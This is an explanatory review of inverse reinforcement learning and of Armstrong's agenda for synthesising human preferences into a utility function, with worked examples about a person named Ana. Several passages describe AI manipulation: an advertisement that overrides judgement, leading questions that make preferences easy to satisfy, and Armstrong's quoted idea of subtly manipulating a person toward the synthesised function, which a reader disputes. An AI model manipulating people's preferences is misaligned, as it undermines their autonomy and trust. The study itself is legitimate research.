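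### From purchases to plans

People often do things for the sake of what comes later. Ana might take a dull course because it leads to a better job. Researchers model this with a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states she can be in, the actions open to her, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Here the reward function assigns a number to each move between states. Her *policy* specifies what she does in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

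*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that explains a given policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and characterises all the reward functions that would make it so. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell therefore added a criterion for choosing among them. This can make the answer unique, but the criterion comes from the designer, so it adds no information about Ana.

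Since people don't always choose optimally, later methods mostly assumed *Boltzmann rationality*. On this model, the probability that Ana takes an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes it and acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If A is worth 1 more to her than B and β is 1, she takes A 73% of the time. If β is 3, she takes it 95% of the time. She makes small mistakes more often than large ones, but the model gives her no systematic biases, such as a tendency to underestimate how long things take. It also can't represent unranked offers, so anyone who uses it will mistake Ana's lack of a ranking between A and B for indifference, as the program that kept asking her to choose between them did.

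### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even if Ana never makes a mistake, her behaviour fits many different reward functions. Suppose that each month she is in job A or job B and can stay or move, and γ is 0.5.

| What she does | Reward R | Reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in A | 0 | 0 |
| Moves from A to B | −1 | 1 |
| Stays in B | 2 | 0 |
| Moves from B to A | 0 | −4 |

Under R, she dislikes moving but enjoys being in B. Staying in B forever is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, so moving there from A is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, better than the 0 she gets by staying in A. Under R′, she enjoys the move itself, gets nothing from being in B and would hate to leave it. Moving to B is again worth 1. Under both reward functions, she moves to B and stays there.

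R′ comes from R by *potential shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for the move from s to s′ by action a. In the table, Φ(A) is 0 and Φ(B) is 4. Behaviour stays the same because the added terms cancel. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state Ana arrives in, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Over her whole future, the total changes only by −Φ of the state she started in, and nothing she does can affect that.

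Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that potential shaping preserves optimal policies. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the decision process, the only other change guaranteed to do so is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

A machine that only advises Ana on her next move can use either R or R′, but the choice matters if the machine also picks the job she starts in. Under R, starting in B is worth 4 and starting in A is worth 1, so the machine should start her in B. Under R′, starting in B is worth 0 and starting in A is worth 1, so it should start her in A and let her enjoy the move.

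Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains ambiguous about a reward function even with unlimited data of various kinds. One ambiguity arises when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose a new job gives Ana a kind manager or a harsh one with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the kind manager and −10 for the harsh one has the same average as 0 for both, so we can't tell from her decision to take the job which rewards she has. In the table below, *redistribution* refers to this ambiguity, a "history" is a complete sequence of states and actions, and "noisy" means that errors follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β.

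| Data | What remains open about the reward function |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Everything except which actions are optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy, β known | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential; rewards for moves she can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of histories | Rewards for impossible moves |
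| Error-free comparisons of lotteries over histories | As for noisy comparisons of whole histories, plus the scale |

Noisy comparisons can be more informative than error-free ones. If Ana never errs, her choice between two histories shows only which is better. If she errs according to the Boltzmann formula, she errs more often when the two are close, so the frequency of her errors shows how much better one is. But as Skalse and colleagues point out, this depends on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds carry no such information.

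Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine only has to find an optimal policy for the same environment. Error-free comparisons are the exception because they give only a ranking, which isn't enough when actions have uncertain results, as with Ana's coin toss between A and D.

The differences between rewards that fit the data matter if the environment changes. Suppose the chance of a kind manager rises to 60%. The rewards of 10 and −10 now average 2, while 0 and 0 still average 0. Rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 also fitted the earlier data, and they now average 200. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the data do not rule out redistribution, the learned reward can have any average value for the actions whose results have changed. The proof assumes that rewards may depend on how an action turns out. Observing Ana under both sets of odds would help, which is why Skalse and colleagues suggest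 combining data from several environments.

### When the agent makes mistakes

Suppose Ana chooses A over B 73% of the time. A might be worth 1 more to her than B, with β equal to 1, or 2 more, with β equal to 0.5. In the second case, she cares more about the choice but chooses less carefully. Skalse and colleagues assume that we know β, but we can't observe it directly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in general. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which maps reward functions to policies and contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

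Suppose Ana takes offer A. If A were withdrawn she would take B, then C, then D. At least three pairs fit.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What a helper should get her |
|---|---|---|
| A is worth 4, B 3, C 2, D 1 | She takes the offer with the highest number | A |
| A is worth −4, B −3, C −2, D −1 | She takes the offer with the lowest number | D |
| Nothing; all offers are worth 0 | She works down the list A, B, C, D by habit | It doesn't matter |

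More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine knows Ana's whole policy and so can predict her perfectly. That policy includes her answers to questions, so asking her whether she wants A won't settle the matter either. If she says yes, a perverse planner may have produced that answer too.

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that returns that policy when given that reward function. One example is the planner that returns that policy for every reward function. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

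A cautious machine can't do well by looking for an action that is acceptable on every reading, either. *Regret* is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Suppose the machine gets Ana offer B. On the numbers 4, 3, 2, 1 its regret is 1, because she could have had A. On the negated numbers its regret is 2, because she could have had D. For any offer, the two regrets add up to 3, the full distance from best to worst, so one of them must be at least half that distance. The general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Tom Everitt and others, is that for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

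### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Doing the same here seems natural, since the idea that Ana wants D and always fails to get it looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

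The habit reading is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits Ana's behaviour, because two short instructions turn the shortest program that writes out that pair into a program for the habit reading. The first applies the planner to the reward function, which produces her policy. The second outputs a planner that always returns this policy, together with a reward of zero.

In the perverse reading, the reward function is the competent reading's with a minus sign in front, and the planner reverses the sign before using it. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same.

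A third construction gives a reward of 1 for whatever Ana does in each state and 0 for anything else. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward then also reproduces her policy. On this reading, she is perfectly rational and her only preference is for the actions she already takes.

Wanting something is a compact explanation of many actions, but a habit can be one too, since it doesn't need a long list of what to do in every situation. The shortest program for the habit may well compute what someone with certain desires would do, and then label the result a habit. This suggests that the program's inner workings contain information that the label leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann allow that details of an agent's algorithm may reveal preferences that its policy does not.

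These pairs make the same predictions, but the difference between them matters for a machine that helps Ana. The machine has to act on what it thinks she wants, and it would do opposite things under the competent and perverse readings. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* draws a comparison with physics, where if two theories of gravity predict exactly the same observations, it makes no practical difference which of them is true.

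The ambiguity also matters when a machine can influence the behaviour it learns from. Suppose it shows Ana a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. On one reading, she is rational and now wants the product. On another, her preferences have not changed and the advertisement overrode her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the machine may manipulate her even if it assigns the first reading a low probability, provided that the reward under that reading is large enough.

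### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about behaviour and simplicity. It doesn't show that people have no preferences, or that nobody can find them by other means.

Even within these limits, part of the argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language designed for the purpose, the right pair could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions above are short. Pairs that are nearly equally simple can also differ greatly in probability. Someone who halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit will consider a pair ten bits longer about a thousand times less likely. If the right pair were the shortest, a few added instructions might be enough to rule out the habit reading.

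So a lot depends on whether the right pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they present this as a conjecture. A full account of Ana's errors would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky asked people about a famous puzzle concerning gambles. Their subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This is decent evidence that our judgements about error contain more information than Ana's behaviour does. But if those judgements depend on culture and on how someone asks the question,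 the same evidence may also be a reason to doubt that there is a single right pair.

A natural reply to the theorem is that people infer each other's preferences every day, and often agree. Ana's sister doesn't seriously consider that Ana might want D. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, will be sufficient.

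Assuming only that Ana is close to rational rules out the perverse reading, but not the reading on which she wants only to do what she does, because on that reading she is perfectly rational. We could also assume that she values states of the world and not actions as such. That rules out the third construction, but some people do care about actions as such. This machine would classify someone who won't tell a lie even to bring about a better result as irrational.

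Another reply is that apparent errors may not be errors. If thinking takes effort, a rough rule that usually works can be the best use of a limited brain, at least in the environment where humans evolved. This could give a principled account of the planner, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult to carry out in practice. They also object that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly what evolution optimises for.

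### What a slightly wrong model costs

Any normative assumption a designer chooses will be a little wrong about Ana. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts writing it a month before the deadline, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that she underestimated how long it would take. A machine built on the assumption that she overvalues immediate rewards might instead infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

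Chan, Critch and Dragan studied a short-sighted agent in *Human irrationality* (2021). The agent moves around a grid with a good reward at the top and a poorer one at the bottom. It looks at most four steps ahead, so it sees only the bottom reward and goes there. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. In their experiments, with randomly generated decision processes and a driving task, this kind of wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the observer knew which bias the agent had, some biases even made the reward easier to infer.

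That is a large error in the model, but Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error can do as much damage. They assume that actions vary continuously and that the machine picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely. For any assumed model, any data and any allowed error, however small, they construct a hypothetical person who stays within that error of the model in every situation, but for whom the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

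In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether she prefers low numbers or high ones. The machine sees her choose a single number close to 1, so the standard model infers a high θ. But suppose that when θ is below 0.001, the real person has a quirk that makes her a billion times more likely to choose numbers in a tiny interval around that one. If the interval is narrow enough, the quirk hardly affects her behaviour overall, but it makes a very low θ by far the best explanation of what the machine saw.

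Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a person is unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the point a machine happens to observe. They also prove a more hopeful result for cases where both the true and the assumed policy are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if you raise the reward for chocolate, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the error in the model of the person's behaviour, averaged over the situations she actually gets into. Here c measures how strongly the condition holds. A more accurate model of the person therefore gives a smaller bound on the error in the inferred parameters.

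This guarantee can be weak. When the person's only error is a false belief about what her actions will lead to, Hong and colleagues' bound on the model error grows with 1/(1 − γ)². For someone who plans well ahead (γ = 0.99), with five actions and rewards of at most 1, a difference of 0.01 between true and believed probabilities gives a bound of 1,000, which is too large to rule out anything of interest. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

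Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. In three grid worlds, they simulated agents who underestimated the risk of slipping or were short-sighted. When these agents were close to the assumed model, the errors in the inferred reward were small. Ten people then played a game of landing a spacecraft. They tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and used its policy as the true human behaviour. The inferred reward steadily improved as they moved the machine's model of the player from near-optimal play towards this policy.

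In that game, the machine had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. It did not have to allow for the possibility that a player might want to crash. The experiment therefore shows that inference can work despite an imperfect model of human error when the designers already know what sort of thing people want.

Results for the general case are less reassuring. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly how far a person may depart from each of the standard models, including optimality and Boltzmann rationality, before the inferences become faulty. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This is compatible with the result about log-concave policies, which covers a narrower set of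 cases. Before relying on that result for Ana, somebody would have to check that it covers her case, which requires knowing a good deal about how she makes mistakes.

### Learning the errors

One could try to learn a model of human error instead of assuming one. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a neural network as the planner. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that we already know what she wants in some of the tasks.

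They simulated twelve agents on 14 by 14 grids with rewards on seven squares. One agent was optimal. Five had biases: one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, one gave in to temptation, and one planned around it. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. When some rewards were known, 7,000 demonstrations came with their rewards, and the method had to infer the rewards for the remaining 1,000.

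Shah and colleagues then found the optimal plan for the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward it earned. They also tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves after the grid's walls had changed.

| Method | True reward obtained, average of 12 agents | True reward obtained, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
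| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both together, starting from an untrained planner | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues considered the gain small compared with what they lost by using a neural network to plan. When they replaced the network with an exact planning method, they obtained 98.1% of the reward for the optimal agent. The exact method did about as well for most of the biased agents without noise, even though it wrongly assumed that they were optimal. It failed badly for some of the noisy agents, obtaining only 8.7% for the one whose sole fault was Boltzmann noise. Its average was 71.9%. A better network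 might reduce the loss from approximate planning.

A better network wouldn't fix the problem in the last row of the table. With no push towards rationality, the method predicted the optimal agent's moves better than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. It obtained the same 2.6% for all twelve agents, which suggests that the rewards hardly depended on which agent the method was given. The planner had probably learned to predict the moves without using the rewards, as in the reading on which Ana wants nothing and acts by habit. A designer who chose the method that best predicted behaviour would have picked this one.

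The assumptions that prevented this are harder to justify for people than for simulated agents. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that someone has the same biases across tasks, since people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. Ana may be careful with contracts but bad at estimating how long a journey takes. And if the machine is to learn her errors from tasks in which we know what she wants, someone has to specify what she wants in those tasks. We can probably assume that she wants to win when she plays chess, but not when her opponent is a small child.

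## Can preferences be found inside the mind and assembled?

Two programs might answer every job offer on Ana's behalf in the same way. One looks up the message in a table and prints the listed reply. The other works out what her week would be like in the new job and accepts if it would be better than her present week. They follow the same strategy, but only the second contains anything that resembles a preference. This is why Nesov suspects that extraction may need the agent's program as well as its strategy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about behaviour leaves that possibility open.

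Armstrong's research agenda of June 2019 is the fullest attempt to solve both problems this way. It aims to construct a single utility function from one person at one time. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode, presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions. Armstrong thought the agenda had at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing some ideas that would help other methods. He saw many gaps in the details but no large conceptual hole, though he added that the organisers of the Dartmouth conference could have said the same of their plan to develop AI over a summer.

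### Comparisons inside a mental model

Armstrong introduces the idea with a story about evolution, which he offers as inspiration rather than accurate history. Baby turtles crawl towards light because the sea used to be brighter than the land. They do this without needing a goal, and artificial lights now lead them astray. An animal that plans needs a model of its surroundings to predict where each plan leads, and a way to rank the results. Armstrong looks for human preferences in models of this kind.

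A *partial preference* compares two situations inside such a model, along one axis, with everything else held constant. One of his examples is "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". If Ana imagines job B with a shorter commute and finds it better, she also has a partial preference, because she has compared only the two commutes and not two complete universes.

*One-step hypothetical preferences* gives a formal version. Fixing some variables in a person's model and leaving the rest open picks out a set of states. A judgement takes two such sets and returns a number. Its sign shows which set the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly. For example, someone thinking about four friends may track which of the six possible pairs are sleeping together, and what each of the other two friends believes about each pair. If she values honesty, she may judge it worse for one friend to believe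 a falsehood about two others than to know the truth. Armstrong later noticed that his definition of a partial preference couldn't express "the more people smile, the better the world is", because it compared only two fixed values. He revised it in *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*.

Armstrong says that calling these judgements the person's preferences is a normative assumption, a definition that "the universe does not compel us" to adopt. Because this assumption concerns what happens in the brain and not just what the person does, the theorem does not apply to it. Armstrong accepts that the assumption conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the roles they play.

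One commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences* doubted that judgements are as consistent as the formal version requires. A person may prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. Armstrong replied that such a preference is conditional, as when someone wants to eat something different from what she had yesterday. The commenter accepted that this helps, but worried that if a formal model can so easily miss a condition in an example about fruit, it may miss more important ones elsewhere. The commenter also doubted that anything in the mind *is* a preference. The word may only be our label for a pattern in what people do, in which case a search of Ana's brain would find the mechanism behind the pattern but no preference.

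Even if the judgements are in Ana's brain, someone has to decide which of them are hers. In a discussion with Armstrong, another commenter pointed out that a person who thinks about somebody else runs a small model of that person, with its own labels for better and worse. When Ana imagines what her father would say about job B, the verdict "a disgrace" occurs in her brain, but it isn't her verdict. The commenter thought that "my model" and "my label" still lacked rigorous definitions, but was most optimistic about this approach to learning values. Reflexes require a similar decision. Armstrong doesn't count them as values, but he does count a person's attitude to them, such as a wish not to be afraid of flying.

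### What the symbols refer to

If a scanner found the thought "I wish I was rich" in Ana's brain, someone would still have to work out which activity stands for "I" and which for "rich". Armstrong proposes to solve this *symbol grounding problem* by measurement. He counts an inner variable as standing for wealth if knowing its value lets you predict how wealthy the person is. He warns that this invites overfitting, because with a hundred billion neurons to choose from, one could build a contrived variable that tracks almost anything, such as the price of tin. There must therefore be limits on which inner variables count.

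Most symbols correlate with many things, which Armstrong calls their "web of connotations". In ordinary life it makes little difference which of these things a preference is about, because they occur together. For example, to people who want "natural" products, the word usually suggests healthy, traditional and non-polluting. When technology makes it unclear what is natural, these connotations may still be clear enough to guide a machine.

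Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (October 2019) describes a case in which the connotations no longer occur together. A robot sorts red cubes, called rubes, and blue eggs, called bleggs, and then meets a purple icosahedron. Because the colour is halfway between red and blue, the robot goes by its next strongest connotation, the sharpness of the edges, and treats the object as closer to a rube. A robot with different connotations might treat it as a blegg. Purple cubes and purple eggs raise a similar problem. The robot could ignore them, value them as partial rubes and bleggs, or sort them into two spare bins, and these three policies agree on all the red cubes and blue eggs it has already sorted.

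Charlie Steiner, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* (2019), thought this step hid much of the difficulty. An AI trained only to predict people will tend to describe them in more detail than they use themselves, so its concepts may apply differently to new cases. Today, the goal of being "healthy" and a list of what each organ should be doing may lead to the same treatments. With better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to preserve the organs as described would refuse. A reader replied that human brains differ in how they encode the world, yet a visitor to a foreign country can learn its people's values reasonably well. Steiner answered that the visitor probably does this by learning their concepts, and would do much worse after seeing only a snippet of their behaviour.

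A commenter on the agenda pointed out that the machine has symbols too, and must connect Ana's "rich" to its own model of the world and to the actions it can take. If designers could ground both sets of symbols, the commenter asked, couldn't they just tell the machine to follow what people mean by "human values" and skip the partial preferences? That would save a lot of work, but people who share the phrase still disagree about new cases, so somebody would have to decide whose use of it the machine should follow.

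### Questions that nobody asks

At any moment, Ana has few partial preferences in mind. She isn't thinking about her taste in music while she reads a contract, though she could answer a question about it at once. There are too many questions to ask her all of them, and asking them might change her preferences. A machine rewarded for satisfying the preferences it finds would have a reason to ask questions that lead her to form preferences that are easy to satisfy.

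Armstrong's solution is the one-step hypothetical, a brief intervention that makes a person model a situation and judge it. It could be a friend's question, an email or something on television. The person has to think about the situation but doesn't have to answer. *One-step hypothetical preferences* considers every short intervention that could occur within, say, a week, and pairs each with the judgement it would produce if it came first. The AI has to estimate these judgements, because nobody could carry out so many interventions and only one could actually come first.

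Some of the questions are strange, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe. Armstrong wants to know how people first react to a new problem, without making them smarter or leading them through a long argument. A reader asked whether the questions would reveal hidden preferences or just force people to choose. Armstrong said they would do a bit of both, but he expected the pattern of answers to contain a lot of information even where the answers contradict each other.

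Other questions set off a chain of reasoning. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of a relic threatened by the fire at Notre-Dame. Ten firefighters can save it, but there is a 10% chance that all of them will die, which averages to one death. If a person answers by weighing the lives against the relic, the answer is composite and may contain nothing beyond the simpler preferences that went into it.

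Each partial preference also needs a weight to represent its strength. Armstrong would reduce the weight of preferences about extreme situations, where the usual connotations no longer hold, even if the person feels certain about them. Some preferences rest on factual mistakes, as when people expect reaching a goal to satisfy them for years but get used to it within months.

The weights may be the hardest part to measure. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* pointed out that people struggle to use a consistent scale when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and don't notice the inconsistency. A model fitted to their survey answers would treat this distortion as part of what they want. The commenter would rather have the machine learn about such distortions from other evidence and correct for them.

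### From comparisons to numbers

Next, the method groups similar partial preferences and generalises each group into a single criterion for comparing any two possible worlds. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft. Armstrong wrote that standard machine learning seemed capable of this.

Wei Dai disagreed strongly. He values positive conscious experiences, but he can't say whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He considered this a very hard philosophical problem and suggested finding out how people do philosophy, so that we could teach it to an AI. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning isn't up to the task yet, but thought the problem belonged to symbol grounding. It is no easier there, because grounding by correlation needs an outer variable to compare with the inner one, and nobody can measure consciousness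 the way they measure wealth. In daily life, consciousness correlates with having a face and crying out when hurt, but a machine can't tell from those signs whether a simulated person feels anything.

Once the preferences are general, they have to be combined. Armstrong first gave each partial preference its own normalised utility function and added these up according to weight. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, he reports that this fails and gives an abstract example, restated here with Ana's evenings. She would rather see her father than go to the cinema. She would rather do either than the ironing, and she prefers the cinema to the gym and to a work call. Each of these five comparisons has a weight of 1, so the winner gains half a point and the loser loses half a point. Seeing her father wins twice and gets 1 point. The cinema wins three times and loses once, so it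 also gets 1 point, even though she would rather see her father. If she adds that she prefers the cinema to the dentist, the cinema scores higher than seeing her father.

The replacement treats each comparison as a spring that pulls two options towards a certain distance apart. If preference i has weight wᵢ and ranks Hᵢ above Gᵢ, the best utility function U minimises the "energy"

Σ wᵢ (wᵢ − (U(Hᵢ) − U(Gᵢ)))².

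With the cinema at 0, this puts her father at ⅔, the ironing at −⅔, and the gym and the work call at −1. Ana's preference for the cinema over the dentist no longer counts in the cinema's favour. But the ironing now ranks above the gym, although Ana has never compared them and hasn't expressed a stronger dislike of either.

The formula uses the weight twice, to set how far apart a comparison should put two options and to set the comparison's priority when it conflicts with others. Armstrong thinks these generally go together in humans, so that someone who only slightly prefers one option isn't too concerned about the order. But the two can differ, as with Ana, whose preference for an extra 20 euros a month is small but quite definite.

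The sorting robot has the following weights, where the "right" bin is the rube bin for rubes and the blegg bin for bleggs.

| Comparison | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | none |

These weights are inconsistent, since 12 and 12 make 24, not 20. With the floor at 0, let x be the value of a rube in the right bin and −x its value in the wrong one. The energy is then 20(20 − 2x)² + 24(12 − x)², which is lowest at x = 10.46. The same calculation gives 8.60 for bleggs.

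The conveyor belt is a harder case. The robot dislikes it when an object moves a step along the belt towards the exit, with a weight of 1 per step, but it has no preference that compares a blegg on the belt with a blegg anywhere else. A single utility function can't leave that comparison open, so the method gives unconnected groups of outcomes the same average value. A blegg at the start of the belt is then worth 2, and its value falls step by step to −2 when it leaves the room. Armstrong himself calls these values odd, since the common-sense values would start at 0 and go down to −4.

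### Why the result should be a utility function

Armstrong knows that human preferences are very far from being a utility function, but he wants one because he thinks utility functions are much more stable when an agent can modify itself. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather construct a stable version deliberately than start with an unstable one and let it drift until it settles. Utility functions are also easier to move from one agent or situation to another. Petersen's results about agents that plan ahead somewhat weaken the stability argument, which resembles Wentworth and Lorell's case for filling gaps. Armstrong was unsure whether partial preferences need to be made complete before they are combined.

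One commenter was otherwise impressed but was not convinced that a utility function is the right type of object. Suppose you want a robot to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it, and you have a detector that scores how corrigible any decision process is. A utility function scores states of the world, so to use the detector you have to work out which decision process each state contains, score it, and convert the score into utility. Each conversion can introduce errors. The commenter conceded that defining the goal through states of the world might be what keeps it stable as the agent becomes more intelligent.

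Another reader asked what the function's domain was, and whether it included the AI's own internal states. In the agenda, Armstrong says the function depends on states of the world and of the person, including their history, since people hold preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead. This specifies what kinds of fact may matter, but it doesn't supply a model of the world in which to state them.

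### Preferences about oneself and about preferences

Armstrong wants to understand black holes himself, which is different from wanting somebody to understand them. He calls this an *identity preference* and thinks that such preferences are more fragile than those about the world, so a plain sum might sacrifice them too easily. In the toy model, a second robot sorts objects in the same room. Asked in advance, the first robot says it doesn't matter which of them does the work. Asked halfway through, it wants to achieve at least as much as the other. Its utility is then roughly the smaller of 2U and U + U′, where U is its own achievement and U′ is the other robot's. If it has 3 and the other has 5, one more for itself raises its utility from 6 to 8, while one more for the other changes nothing. Once it is ahead, it doesn't care who sorts the next object. The synthesis can use this later answer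 if the robot has a meta-preference for following its future judgement.

Meta-preferences mostly work by changing the weights of other preferences. The robot wants its preferences about rubes and bleggs to mirror each other, with a weight of 1, and it wants only preferences involving bins to matter, with a weight of 2. The first meta-preference moves each weight 1 closer to that of its counterpart, so 20 and 17 become 19 and 18, and 12 and 9 become 11 and 10. Minimising the energy again gives about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. The second cancels both preferences about the belt, whose weights are only 2 and 1, and this removes the odd values for bleggs.

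A meta-preference can only act on preferences below it in an ordering, because otherwise it could reinforce or undermine itself. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight. A meta-preference doesn't always override the preferences below it. A vague wish to conform to some standard needn't override a strong love for a particular person. People may also have views about the synthesis, such as that it should give less weight to preferences they express inconsistently. Armstrong combines these views by his standard method, even if people object to that method, because the process needs a starting point.

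Steiner trusted this part least. People often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. The agenda relies on many separate judgements of this kind, and Steiner thought it lacked an explicit model of the person to keep them consistent. He liked the agenda better than most proposals, but thought it had too many hand-designed parts. He compared it to early work on image recognition, in which hand-designed features eventually lost to larger models with more computing power.

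Armstrong's attempt to rank the *Star Wars* films provides a little evidence on both sides. He had no complete ranking in his head, so he started with a few clear comparisons, added criteria as they occurred to him, and then removed the cycles. He expected that he would have produced a substantially different list in another mood, and took this as support for his view that people construct their preference orderings rather than discover them. But he wasn't sure that the meta-preferences he had used were really meta-preferences. One was largely subconscious, and another, his wish to show that *Revenge of the Sith* wasn't a bad film, looked like an ordinary preference. If the theory's inventor can't sort his own motives into its categories, a machine will have trouble doing so too.

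People tend to reject values that others impose on them, so when the machine announces its result, Ana may well say "no, that isn't what I want" to almost any function. Armstrong suggested involving her in constructing the function. He also wrote that if we were confident the function was safe, we might want the machine to "subtly manipulate" her preferences towards it. A reader asked why the machine shouldn't let her change the function instead, and pointed out that she would trust the machine less if she discovered the manipulation. Manipulating her is also hard to reconcile with one-step hypotheticals, which Armstrong designed to keep the machine from changing the person it is learning about.

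### Checks against disaster

A synthesis of many harmless preferences could go badly wrong. Armstrong imagines that preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth might somehow extrapolate to "kill everyone". His main protection is that the person's strong preference against killing everyone also goes into the sum. This should usually help, but enough other preferences can outweigh any single one in a weighted sum.

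He also argues that a rough approximation may be good enough. For example, it is obvious to us that an AI would violate people's preferences if it abolished all meaningful human contact because contact sometimes causes pain, so this should also be obvious to a very intelligent AI. A commenter objected that if designers build the synthesis separately and hand over the finished function, the AI's intelligence comes too late to correct it. Armstrong explained that the AI itself would approximate the ideal synthesis. The commenter then asked how to tell an AI to aim for that ideal, and how anyone knows that the ideal captures what we care about. On both points, Armstrong referred to other parts of the agenda and said that more research was needed.

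Designers could also check the finished function against a short list of criteria, but this check relies on their own values, which may differ from Ana's. The synthesis itself removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, but it doesn't remove malice, so a bigoted person's utility function will still be bigoted.

In the toy model, one step can undo the protection that another provides. Strange objects appear on the conveyor belt, some of them alive, floating or glowing, and the robot can press a button to stop them. If an object counts as half a rube and half a blegg, then under the robot's original values it may lose 3.22 by letting the object leave the room, and more by putting it in the wrong bin. A cautious robot would therefore give up as much as 3.22 to press the button. But the penalty for letting objects leave comes from the preferences about the belt, which the second meta-preference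 has cancelled. The robot can then ignore the strange objects without losing anything, so the button has no value to it.

### Values as feelings attached to concepts

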